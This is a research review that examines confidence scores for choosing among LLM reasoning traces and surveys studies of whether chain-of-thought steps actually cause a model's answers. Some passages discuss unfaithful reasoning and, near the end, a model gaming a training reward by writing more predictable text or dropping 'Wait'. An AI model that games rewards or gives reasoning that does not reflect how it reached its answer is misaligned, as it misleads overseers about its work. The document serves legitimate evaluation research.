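Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct each wrote ten responses to every question in MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and two multiple-choice tests of logic, LogiQA and AR-LSAT. Kim and Kim split the responses into steps at punctuation marks and scored them by self-certainty, entropy and average log-probability.

The damage affected only the scoring, so the ten candidate answers stayed the same:

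- **Masking:** the model scores each step with the question in view but not the earlier steps.
- **Query masking:** the model sees neither the earlier steps nor the question.
- **Small scorer:** Qwen2.5-0.5B scores the intact response. A model this small should recognise ordinary phrasing but struggle to follow a long argument.
- **Shuffling:** the steps appear in random order.
- **Paraphrasing:** GPT-4o-mini rewrites each step separately.
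- **Truncation:** the model scores only the beginning of the response.

For a response with n tokens in total, the normal average log-probability is

R = (1/n) Σ log p(token | question, earlier steps, earlier tokens in this step)

and the masked version leaves out the earlier steps:

R_masked = (1/n) Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens in this step)

Suppose two traces for "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" both begin with "3 × 4 = 12". The sound trace continues "2 + 12 = 14" and the broken one "2 + 13 = 15". The probabilities below are invented, and each side of an equation counts as one token.

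| Token | Sound, normal | Sound, masked | Broken, normal | Broken, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "=" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "12" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "2 + 12" or "2 + 13" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "=" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "14" or "15" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average log-probability | −0.17 | −0.64 | −0.90 | −0.67 |

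The sound trace normally scores 0.73 higher than the flawed one, because the flawed trace's 13 contradicts the 12 in the first step. With the first step hidden, 12 and 13 are about equally likely, and the difference shrinks to 0.04. If selection depended on detecting such contradictions, masking would make selection much worse.

### Accuracy by benchmark

The table gives the accuracy of the selected responses in percent.

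| Model and benchmark | Intact | Masked | Query masked | Small scorer | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 95.60 | 95.00 | 95.60 |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 52.02 | 45.45 | 42.93 | 32.83 | 44.44 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 36.39 | 36.39 | 36.32 | 36.09 | 36.39 |
| Qwen, LogiQA | 52.23 | 47.00 | 48.54 | 45.16 | 53.00 |
| Qwen, AR-LSAT | 22.61 | 25.65 | 23.48 | 24.35 | 20.87 |
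| **Qwen, average** | 51.77 | 49.98 | 49.37 | 46.69 | 50.06 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 46.20 | 39.40 | 36.40 | 36.80 | 41.40 |
| Llama, GPQA-Diamond | 29.29 | 26.77 | 24.24 | 24.24 | 24.24 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 30.10 | 26.23 | 24.94 | 28.05 | 28.13 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 38.86 | 36.10 | 35.79 | 36.10 | 36.87 |
| Llama, AR-LSAT | 15.65 | 20.00 | 20.43 | 16.52 | 20.00 |
| **Llama, average** | 32.02 | 29.70 | 28.36 | 28.34 | 30.13 |
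| Phi, MATH-500 | 49.60 | 46.20 | 43.80 | 44.00 | 48.80 |
| Phi, GPQA-Diamond | 21.72 | 24.24 | 22.73 | 22.73 | 27.78 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 32.68 | 32.15 | 31.99 | 32.30 | 32.22 |
| Phi, LogiQA | 36.87 | 35.79 | 36.56 | 33.79 | 36.71 |
| Phi, AR-LSAT | 20.87 | 22.17 | 25.22 | 20.87 | 27.39 |
| **Phi, average** | 32.35 | 32.11 | 32.06 | 30.74 | 34.58 |

Masking lowers the average by only 1.8 points for Qwen, 2.3 for Llama and 0.2 for Phi, but the drops on some benchmarks are large. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen loses 6.6 points under masking and 19.2 with the small scorer. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Llama loses 9.8 points when the model is given neither the question nor the earlier steps, a drop too large to be noise.

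The paper's text doesn't match these tables, apparently because it still uses figures from an earlier version. It reports a rise of 0.75 points for Qwen under masking and a fall of 6.9 for Phi. It also puts the average loss below 1%, but in the tables only shuffling lowers the three-model average by less than a point. The text describes the accuracies as averages over the three confidence scores, but those for intact reasoning match the appendix's figures for self-certainty alone.

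Some of the tables are also inconsistent with each other. For Qwen on GPQA-Diamond with the small scorer, self-certainty falls from 52% to 45% in one version's appendix and from 61.11% to 58.59% in the other's. The 19-point drop is therefore doubtful.

The GSM8K rows also look wrong. They show Qwen failing 64% of grade-school problems, though it solves 96% of competition problems and an appendix table puts its GSM8K accuracy at about 96%. The grader probably marked most correct answers wrong, which would also hide most of any real fall in accuracy. For Phi, the appendix shows GSM8K accuracies of 84% to 86% before damage and 81% to 82% after it. Those falls range from 1.2 to 4.6 points depending on the score, while none of Phi's GSM8K falls in the main tables reaches one point.

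### What a random choice would have scored

Best-of-N selection has little to lose if it was barely better than picking a response at random. The useful quantity is the share of the gain over random choice that survives:

share kept = (damaged − random)/(intact − random)

Suppose damage lowers accuracy from 50% to 49%. The score has kept 95% of its gain over a random pick if a random pick would be right 30% of the time, but only half if it would be right 48% of the time. This random baseline is the share of all ten responses that are right, so calculating it needs no further experiment.

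Kim and Kim seem to give only one random baseline, 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. Phi's intact accuracy there was 21.72%, so self-certainty did no better than chance before any damage. The same is probably true of AR-LSAT, where guessing among five options gives 20% and the three models scored between 16% and 23%.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) report this baseline in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*. They sampled five responses per question from three reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks, then selected one by self-certainty, high confidence or low entropy. Across the 36 combinations of model, benchmark and score, selection beat the average response in 11, tied in 8 and did worse in 17. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the average response was right 67% of the time, compared with 63% for responses selected by self-certainty and 60% for those selected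 by each of the other two scores. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that some scores distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question at close to chance level. For example, the negative entropy of Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.499.

In Gwak and colleagues' experiments, a different kind of score did select responses that were better than average. They averaged entropy within each step and counted abrupt jumps between neighbouring steps, defined as changes more than three standard deviations from that trace's mean change. The response with the fewest jumps was better than average in 10 of 12 combinations and tied in the other two. Smooth transitions may be a sign of sound reasoning, but the count may also partly favour short traces.

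### Where a fall was possible

Accuracy has little room to fall on an easy benchmark, just as it has little room to fall when the score is at chance. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 stayed between 95.0% and 95.6% in every column, and even the weakest intact score selected a correct response 93.2% of the time. Most questions must have had ten or nearly ten correct responses, so almost any choice would be correct.

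Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing and truncation only on this combination. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question out of 500, for self-certainty and log-probability, and left it unchanged for entropy. This result would be hard to interpret even on a harder benchmark. Kim and Kim told GPT-4o-mini to keep the logical relationships intact and change the wording as much as possible, so a score that tracked logic should stay the same, while one that tracked fluency might well change.

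Truncation has a similar problem. Responses averaged about 22,000 characters, but selection worked about as well with only a short opening as with the whole text, and slightly better when it used log-probability or entropy. The most likely explanation is that a nearly random choice is good enough on this benchmark, since Zhou and colleagues found that the opening of a response is almost no help in predicting which attempt is right. Truncation also leaves the links between the remaining steps untouched.

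Eight of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark are therefore poor tests: the three on GSM8K, the three on AR-LSAT, Phi on GPQA-Diamond and Qwen on MATH-500. Masking lowered accuracy in all of the other seven, by an average of 4.1 points. The average fall was 5.3 points with query masking, 7.4 with the small scorer and 2.8 with shuffling. Leaving out combinations with low intact accuracy biases these averages towards larger falls, but probably not by enough to explain all of them.

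Self-certainty seems to depend on earlier steps in cases where such an effect could be detected. This doesn't establish that it depends on the logic between steps, because earlier steps also introduce notation, names and numbers that make later text more predictable. For example, self-certainty will be lower for a sentence containing "x" if the definition of "x" is missing from the model's context, whether or not the sentence follows logically.

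### How a stable average can hide changes

Averaging over several scores can make damage look harmless. In one version's appendix, these are Llama's accuracies on MATH-500 with the full model and with the small scorer:

| Score used for selection | Full model | Small scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 46.2% | 38.0% |
| Average log-probability | 21.0% | 33.6% |
| Entropy | 40.8% | 36.4% |
| Average | 36.0% | 36.0% |

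Two scores became worse and the third, log-probability, became much better, so the average did not change. Log-probability was probably selecting worse than chance before the damage, perhaps because it ranks repetitive responses higher, as Kang and colleagues saw with another set of Llama responses. Damaging a score that ranks responses in the wrong order makes its choices more random, which raises accuracy. An improvement after damage is therefore not evidence that the score was insensitive to the links between steps.

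Even for one score, accuracy can stay level while the selected responses change. If damage changes the choice on 60 of 100 questions, with 15 going from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point. The score would have responded strongly to the damage, but in a way that had little to do with correctness. Kim and Kim report accuracies but not how often the choice changed. A rank correlation between the ten scores before and after damage would distinguish a score that does not respond to the links from one that responds in a way that doesn't help find right answers.

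### Evidence for fluency

Small falls in accuracy are consistent with a score that measures fluency or one that measures nothing useful. The factors that affect the scores provide more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that one of these factors is a trace's mix of words and digits.

Wording may also affect a model's confidence in its answer. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) used regressions to predict a model's forced-answer probability from the phrases in its trace, across seven models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. Phrases such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, although a reader would take them for hesitation. Phrases associated with lower confidence included "really stuck", "denote" and "equation let number". The last two probably occur mostly in mathematics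 problems, so their association with lower confidence may partly reflect harder questions.

To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told the models either to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence or to use them. Expected calibration error fell in six of the seven models when they avoided the phrases and in five when they used them, although opposite instructions should have opposite effects on overconfidence. The models also wrote new traces each time, and their accuracy changed, with Qwen2.5 rising from 27.4% to 50.1% when it avoided the phrases. The prompts clearly had some effect, but it is hard to attribute it to the phrases.

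Theory also suggests that likelihood should not be equated with correctness. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so low perplexity means a high length-normalised likelihood. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies compact decoder-only Transformers, a class based on the design behind most language models. It proves that if such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts incorrectly. The proof does not show that such sequences are common among the traces a model writes.

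### Subtracting what survives the damage

Kim and Kim also propose a score that should depend more on the links between steps. Their contrastive score subtracts part of the masked score from the normal one:

R_contrastive = R − α · R_masked

They set α to 0.5, so the sound trace in the earlier example gets a contrastive score of −0.17 − 0.5 × (−0.64) = 0.15. Suppose a second trace, made up of stock phrases that are predictable without any context, has a normal score of −0.15 and a masked score of −0.20. Its normal score is slightly higher than the sound trace's, but its contrastive score is only −0.05, so the sound trace now ranks higher.

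The main test used a contrastive score, calculated by subtracting the query-masked version of self-certainty from self-certainty itself. According to the paper's text, average accuracy over all models and benchmarks rose from 38.72% to 39.11%. Most of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond (34.33% to 35.87%) and LogiQA (42.67% to 43.57%), while accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K and AR-LSAT. These figures come from the earlier version of the paper. In the current version's table, the contrastive score does worse than plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks, so there is no good evidence that it selects better responses.

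The earlier gain may reflect how well each step fits the question rather than the links between steps. It appeared only when Kim and Kim subtracted a score computed with both the question and the earlier steps hidden. When they hid only the earlier steps, average accuracy was 38.59%, slightly below plain self-certainty.

The contrastive score was more sensitive than self-certainty to both changes. The small scorer lowered its average accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 2 for self-certainty, and shuffling lowered it by 1.0 point, compared with 0.5. Kim and Kim take this as a sign that the contrastive score relies more on coherent reasoning. But subtracting one score from a closely related one removes much of what they share, and almost any disturbance could upset the smaller difference that remains.

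## Whether a step that predicts the answer also influences it

A confident step can come before a correct answer without affecting it. Suppose a model is asked "What is 2 + 3 × 4?", writes "Multiply first: 12" with high confidence, and then answers 14. There are three possible causal explanations for why steps like this tend to precede correct answers.

The step may change the answer, so a model that wrote "Add first: 5" instead would have given 20. The model's confidence in the step may change the answer, because a less certain model would have gone back to check. Or the step, the confidence and the answer may all have a common earlier cause, such as the difficulty of the question or the model having already computed 14 while processing it.

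More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a correlation is compatible with all of them, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

| Claim | Intervention | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The step changes the answer | Delete, edit or resample the step, or suppress chosen tokens so that the model has to write others | The answer changes more often than it otherwise would |
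| The confidence changes the answer | Change the internal activations that represent confidence and leave the existing text alone | The model checks more or less, or answers differently |
| Both reflect something settled earlier | Get the answer without the trace, or continue from a point before the step | The answer is just as likely without the step |

The second claim is about the model's internal state. A score that a researcher computes from a finished trace could not have affected that trace, but the model uncertainty that the score reflects might have.

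### Removing or damaging the trace

Truncation and error-insertion tests date from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). A truncation test cuts the trace short and forces an answer. An error-insertion test puts a mistake into one step and lets the model write the rest. If the answer stays the same, the trace may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway, which Lanham and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning. They found its extent varied widely between tasks and often grew as models became more capable.

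To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied it to three older families of open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, which makes their answers match for no interesting reason. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often a model picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options:

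normalised measure = (same answer with and without a trace) / (same letter after shuffling)

Accuracy alone accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the normalised measure (R² = 0.74), even though a high value is supposed to mean that the model depends little on its trace. Accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the original measure (R² = 0.025).

Part of this correlation probably comes from the normalisation itself. A weak model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A strong model that gives the same answer on 85% of questions follows that answer to its new letter when the options are shuffled. With four options, its letter stays the same only about 25% of the time, so it scores 0.85/0.25 = 3.4.

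The original measure can also make a model seem to ignore a trace that it uses. If a model is right 90% of the time both with and without a trace, its two answers must match on at least 80% of questions, even if it uses the trace whenever it has one. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store in their weights the knowledge that a trace would spell out. If so, matching answers would mean that the model could do without the trace, not that it ignored it.

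Accuracy also complicates identifying individual unfaithful traces, those whose stated reasoning did not produce the answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human annotations. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric. Only a language model prompted as a judge did better, at 0.782. Among wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful traces, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance.

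### Continuing from each point in the trace

Resampling avoids putting foreign text into the trace. A researcher stops the trace before a step, lets the model continue many times and counts how often it reaches a given answer. Doing the same after the step gives a second figure, and the difference is the step's estimated effect:

effect of a step = P(answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(answer | trace before the step)

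In reinforcement learning, this difference is called the advantage. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated it for small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using 50 continuations at every step. They mostly measured it for the answer the original trace reached, correct or not.

One trace contained two similar sentences suggesting that the model might have made an error. The first, about the problem setup, had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The second, about the coordinates of a point, exposed a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

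Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 0.1. Near a probability of 0.5, the difference between two estimates, each from 50 continuations, has a standard error of about 0.1. A single comparison would be too noisy to identify a consequential step, so they looked for lasting shifts across neighbouring steps. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, and the share was lower with thinking on.

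They then tested whether language models could identify these steps by reading the trace. Without special training, even the best model scored far below the ceiling set by noise in the labels. Training helped, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. On those, the trained models reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.28 to 0.30, where chance is about 0.02 and the ceiling is about 0.6, compared with only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct answer. The result for wrong answers may overstate the models' ability, because the consequential step in those traces is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. They tested only language models, so people might do better or worse.

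Resampling can also show that something that came before the trace determined the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint in the prompt favouring one answer. At least one step was consequential in 58% of traces without the hint and 15% of traces with it. The model chose the hinted answer 95% of the time with the hint and 37% of the time without it. So in most of the hinted traces, the reasoning steps had little influence on the answer, however confident they may have looked.

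The evidence on mathematics is harder to interpret. With thinking turned on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every continuation from the first step includes a new reasoning trace, so a high probability of a correct ending may only mean that the model can reliably solve the problem by reasoning, not that it already has the answer.

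Wrong answers usually became settled only after the first step. With thinking off, at most 3% of wrong responses were likely to end in their particular wrong answer from the first step onward. With thinking on, the figure was 12.4%. Something in the trace therefore usually contributed to the error, which is consistent with the opening of a trace being only weak evidence of whether that attempt will succeed.

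### Steps that matter without changing the odds

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used nearly the same method but tracked the probability of the correct answer, estimated from 128 continuations. They called this the potential of a partial trace. They studied correct traces on AIME 2024 questions that the model did not always solve. The potential rose more or less steadily in only 15% to 45% of these traces, depending on the model. In the others, it often dropped when the model followed an unhelpful approach, then recovered.

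Some correct answers depended little on the reasoning before them. The potential stayed near zero until very late in 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, usually because the model had guessed. Qwen3-32B, the largest reasoning model tested, had no such late jumps.

A step can be necessary even when the potential stays flat. If a model always carries out a long multiplication correctly, writing it down will not change the odds of success, because every continuation would have included it, but the answer may still depend on it. Resampling compares a step with what the model would usually write next, so essential steps that the model does reliably score low.

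Looking only at correct traces also creates an upward trend in potential, even if the typical step doesn't help. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next step takes it to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average over all traces stays at 0.5, but 80% of the traces that end correctly took the better step, so their average after the step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential of correct traces can never fall from one token to the next.

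Perhaps their best evidence that the text of a trace influences the answer comes from giving one model the beginning of another's trace. A weaker model did clearly better on problems it had previously failed when given as little as 20% of a stronger model's trace. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, benefited from partial traces by gpt-oss-20b. The weaker model could not have settled on the correct answers before reading the trace, since it could not solve the problems. Some partial traces may already have contained the answer, but this is less likely for the first fifth of a trace on a hard problem.

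### Edits that the model repairs

If a model reaches the same answer after someone damages a step, it may have ignored the step or corrected the damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found many cases of correction. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in traces from nine open-weight reasoning models, then sampled eight continuations of each edited trace. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a passage from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated trace.

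After an edit to the trace, most models still gave the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. For edits 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B did so on 99.3% of problems and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 65.3%. Every model had already solved every problem, which made recovery easier. A weak model that had solved a problem by luck might fail later attempts even without an edit, so the edits may not explain all of the smaller model's failures.

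The edits clearly affected the reasoning even when the answer did not change, so a test that recorded only the final answer would not detect these effects. After the inserted Wikipedia passage, traces became 53% to 167% longer for seven of the nine models and more than 600% longer for the other two. Models often wrote "Wait" and then pointed out that the inserted text was irrelevant or wrong.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems more consistently than any other edit, although it was meant to preserve the content. A non-reasoning model rewrote the whole trace up to the point of the edit in a more assertive style. Afterwards, 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unedited traces, and the traces were often much shorter. Comparing paraphrasing with the other edits is somewhat unfair because they changed only one step. Still, the result complicates the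 criticism that confidence scores respond to fluency instead of logic, because a trace's style can affect whether the model checks its work.

Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's edited trace. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's traces. The 1.5B model succeeded on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, barely better than with its own. This seems to conflict with Bachmann and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's trace helps a weaker one. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference, because a stronger model's trace helps less on problems that the weaker model has already solved.

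Forcing an answer straight after an edit prevents the model from repairing the edit, but it can make the answer look more dependent on the edited step than it normally is. Letting the model continue freely can make the answer look less dependent. When the edit inserts random characters or encyclopedia text, which the model would never write itself, its response may be a poor guide to how it handles an ordinary mistake. Resampling keeps the text natural but takes a lot of compute. Sampling 50 continuations at each step of a 300-step trace requires 15,000 continuations.

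These methods can only change the reasoning that a model writes down, but the model may also do part of its reasoning inside the network.

### Suppressing words that go with wrong answers

A word can be more common in wrong traces and still help the model reach right answers. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of various words at the start of each paragraph in a trace. For R1-32B, a distilled model from DeepSeek, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% in wrong traces and 15.4% in right ones. "Alternatively" and "But" were also more probable in wrong traces, while "Therefore" and "First" were more probable in right ones.

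They then stopped the models from writing one or both groups of words and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH.

| Model | No suppression | Words linked to right answers suppressed | Words linked to wrong answers suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

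Suppressing "Wait" and similar words, which are linked to wrong answers, lowered accuracy for R1-32B and QwQ-32B by about four points, more than suppressing the words linked to right answers did. This suggests that "Wait" and similar words don't cause the errors they predict. The likely reason is that the models write "Wait" when something has gone wrong and it sometimes helps them recover.

The third model, s1.1-32B, learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, and suppressing either group raised its accuracy. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it may have copied the words without learning when to use them. They call the experiment exploratory. The differences could partly be noise, since a single AIME question moves the average by 1.1 points if the three benchmarks have equal weight.

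There is some evidence that adding "Wait" to a reasoning trace helps. Von Recum and colleagues edited traces for logic problems and inserted the word after the edit. This raised the share of problems on which most continuations were right by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was unrelated text placed early in the trace. The gain was about one point or less when the edit was a wrong step or a false fact. The word seems to be most useful when the model has lost track of the question entirely.

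### Changing confidence inside the network

Experiments that alter a model's activations can change its confidence directly. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and without a reasoning trace. They showed the model a question and the answer it had given, then asked for its confidence.

The two positions that mattered most were the line break right after the answer and the colon right before the confidence rating. Four kinds of experiment support this.

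- **Steering:** adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations at either position raised or lowered the stated confidence. The effect peaked in earlier layers at the line break (21 to 25) than at the colon (30 to 35).
- **Patching:** replacing the activations of the answer tokens with averages made the stated confidence collapse. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
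- **Swapping:** moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, though the question and answer stayed the same.
- **Blocking attention:** preventing the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, roughly twice the control rate.

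The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and retrieve it when asked how confident it is. This assessment reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

Kumaran and colleagues could also decode confidence from positions where changing the activations had no effect, including the token right after the line break. A probe can therefore predict confidence or correctness from information that the model does not use at that point. However, if an intervention at one position has no effect, the model may still be using the same information from somewhere else. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, disrupting the line break alone did little, apparently because tokens throughout the trace contained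 copies of the information.

These experiments explain where the stated number comes from, but they do not test the second causal claim because the model had already given its answer. Testing it would require changing the confidence activations partway through a trace and seeing whether the model then does more checking or reaches a different answer.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared correlational and causal measures more directly, though not for confidence scores. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to find which features were active when a model answered directly and which were active when it answered after a trace. Three correlational measures described how much the two sets overlapped. The causal measure was how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the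 shared features from the direct run.

Removing these features often had a large effect, but the amount of overlap barely predicted its size. Across five models and four datasets, average rank correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.22. An example with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. On one easy dataset, the median fall for both Qwen3 models was close to the maximum of 1, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict. Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, so the results provide little evidence about traces that change the answer.

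### When prediction is enough

Whether a step influences the answer may not matter when a score is used to choose a response or decline to answer, because the score only has to rank the responses it will be used on. Hwang and colleagues took 32 responses to each AIME 2024 question, discarded the 20% with the least favourable mix of words and held a vote among the rest. Compared with plain majority voting, this gained two questions out of 30 for QwQ-32B, one for s1.1-32B and none for R1-32B. The gains are tiny, but they come from the same kinds of words whose suppression lowered accuracy in two of the models.

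A signal can be useful for prediction but harmful as a target. Suppose, for example, that a model writes "Wait" only on hard questions, where doing so raises its accuracy from 40% to 60%.

| Questions | Contains "Wait" | Accuracy | Accuracy if the model never writes "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | No | 90% | 90% |
| Hard half | Yes | 60% | 40% |
| All | | 75% | 65% |

A system that withholds every answer containing "Wait" will be right on 90% of the questions it answers, compared with 75% if it answers everything. This is true even though the word helps the model on hard questions.

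The rule can fail under distribution shift, when the responses in use differ from those used to test the score. If a new prompt tells the model to double-check everything, it may write "Wait" on easy questions too, and the system will withhold nearly every answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, whole-response probabilities even reversed direction between GSM8K and MATH. A causal relationship can also change between settings, but knowing why a score works makes it easier to guess when it will stop working.

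Using the score as a training reward creates the shift deliberately. If the reward favours responses without "Wait", the model can earn it by dropping the word, and overall accuracy falls to 65%. The score also no longer identifies hard questions, because no response contains the word. Comparing only responses to the same question would not fix this. On a hard question, the reward would still favour an attempt without "Wait", which is right 40% of the time, over one with it, which is right 60% of the time.

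A reward based on average token probability carries a similar risk, since a model can raise it by writing more predictable text without reasoning any better. Rewards that compare stated confidence with the outcome, such as those in CALIBER and RLCR, reduce this risk because they also depend on whether the answer is right. Best-of-N selection does not change the model, but as N grows, it selects responses with increasingly high scores, including any that score well for the wrong reason, such as those stuck repeating themselves.
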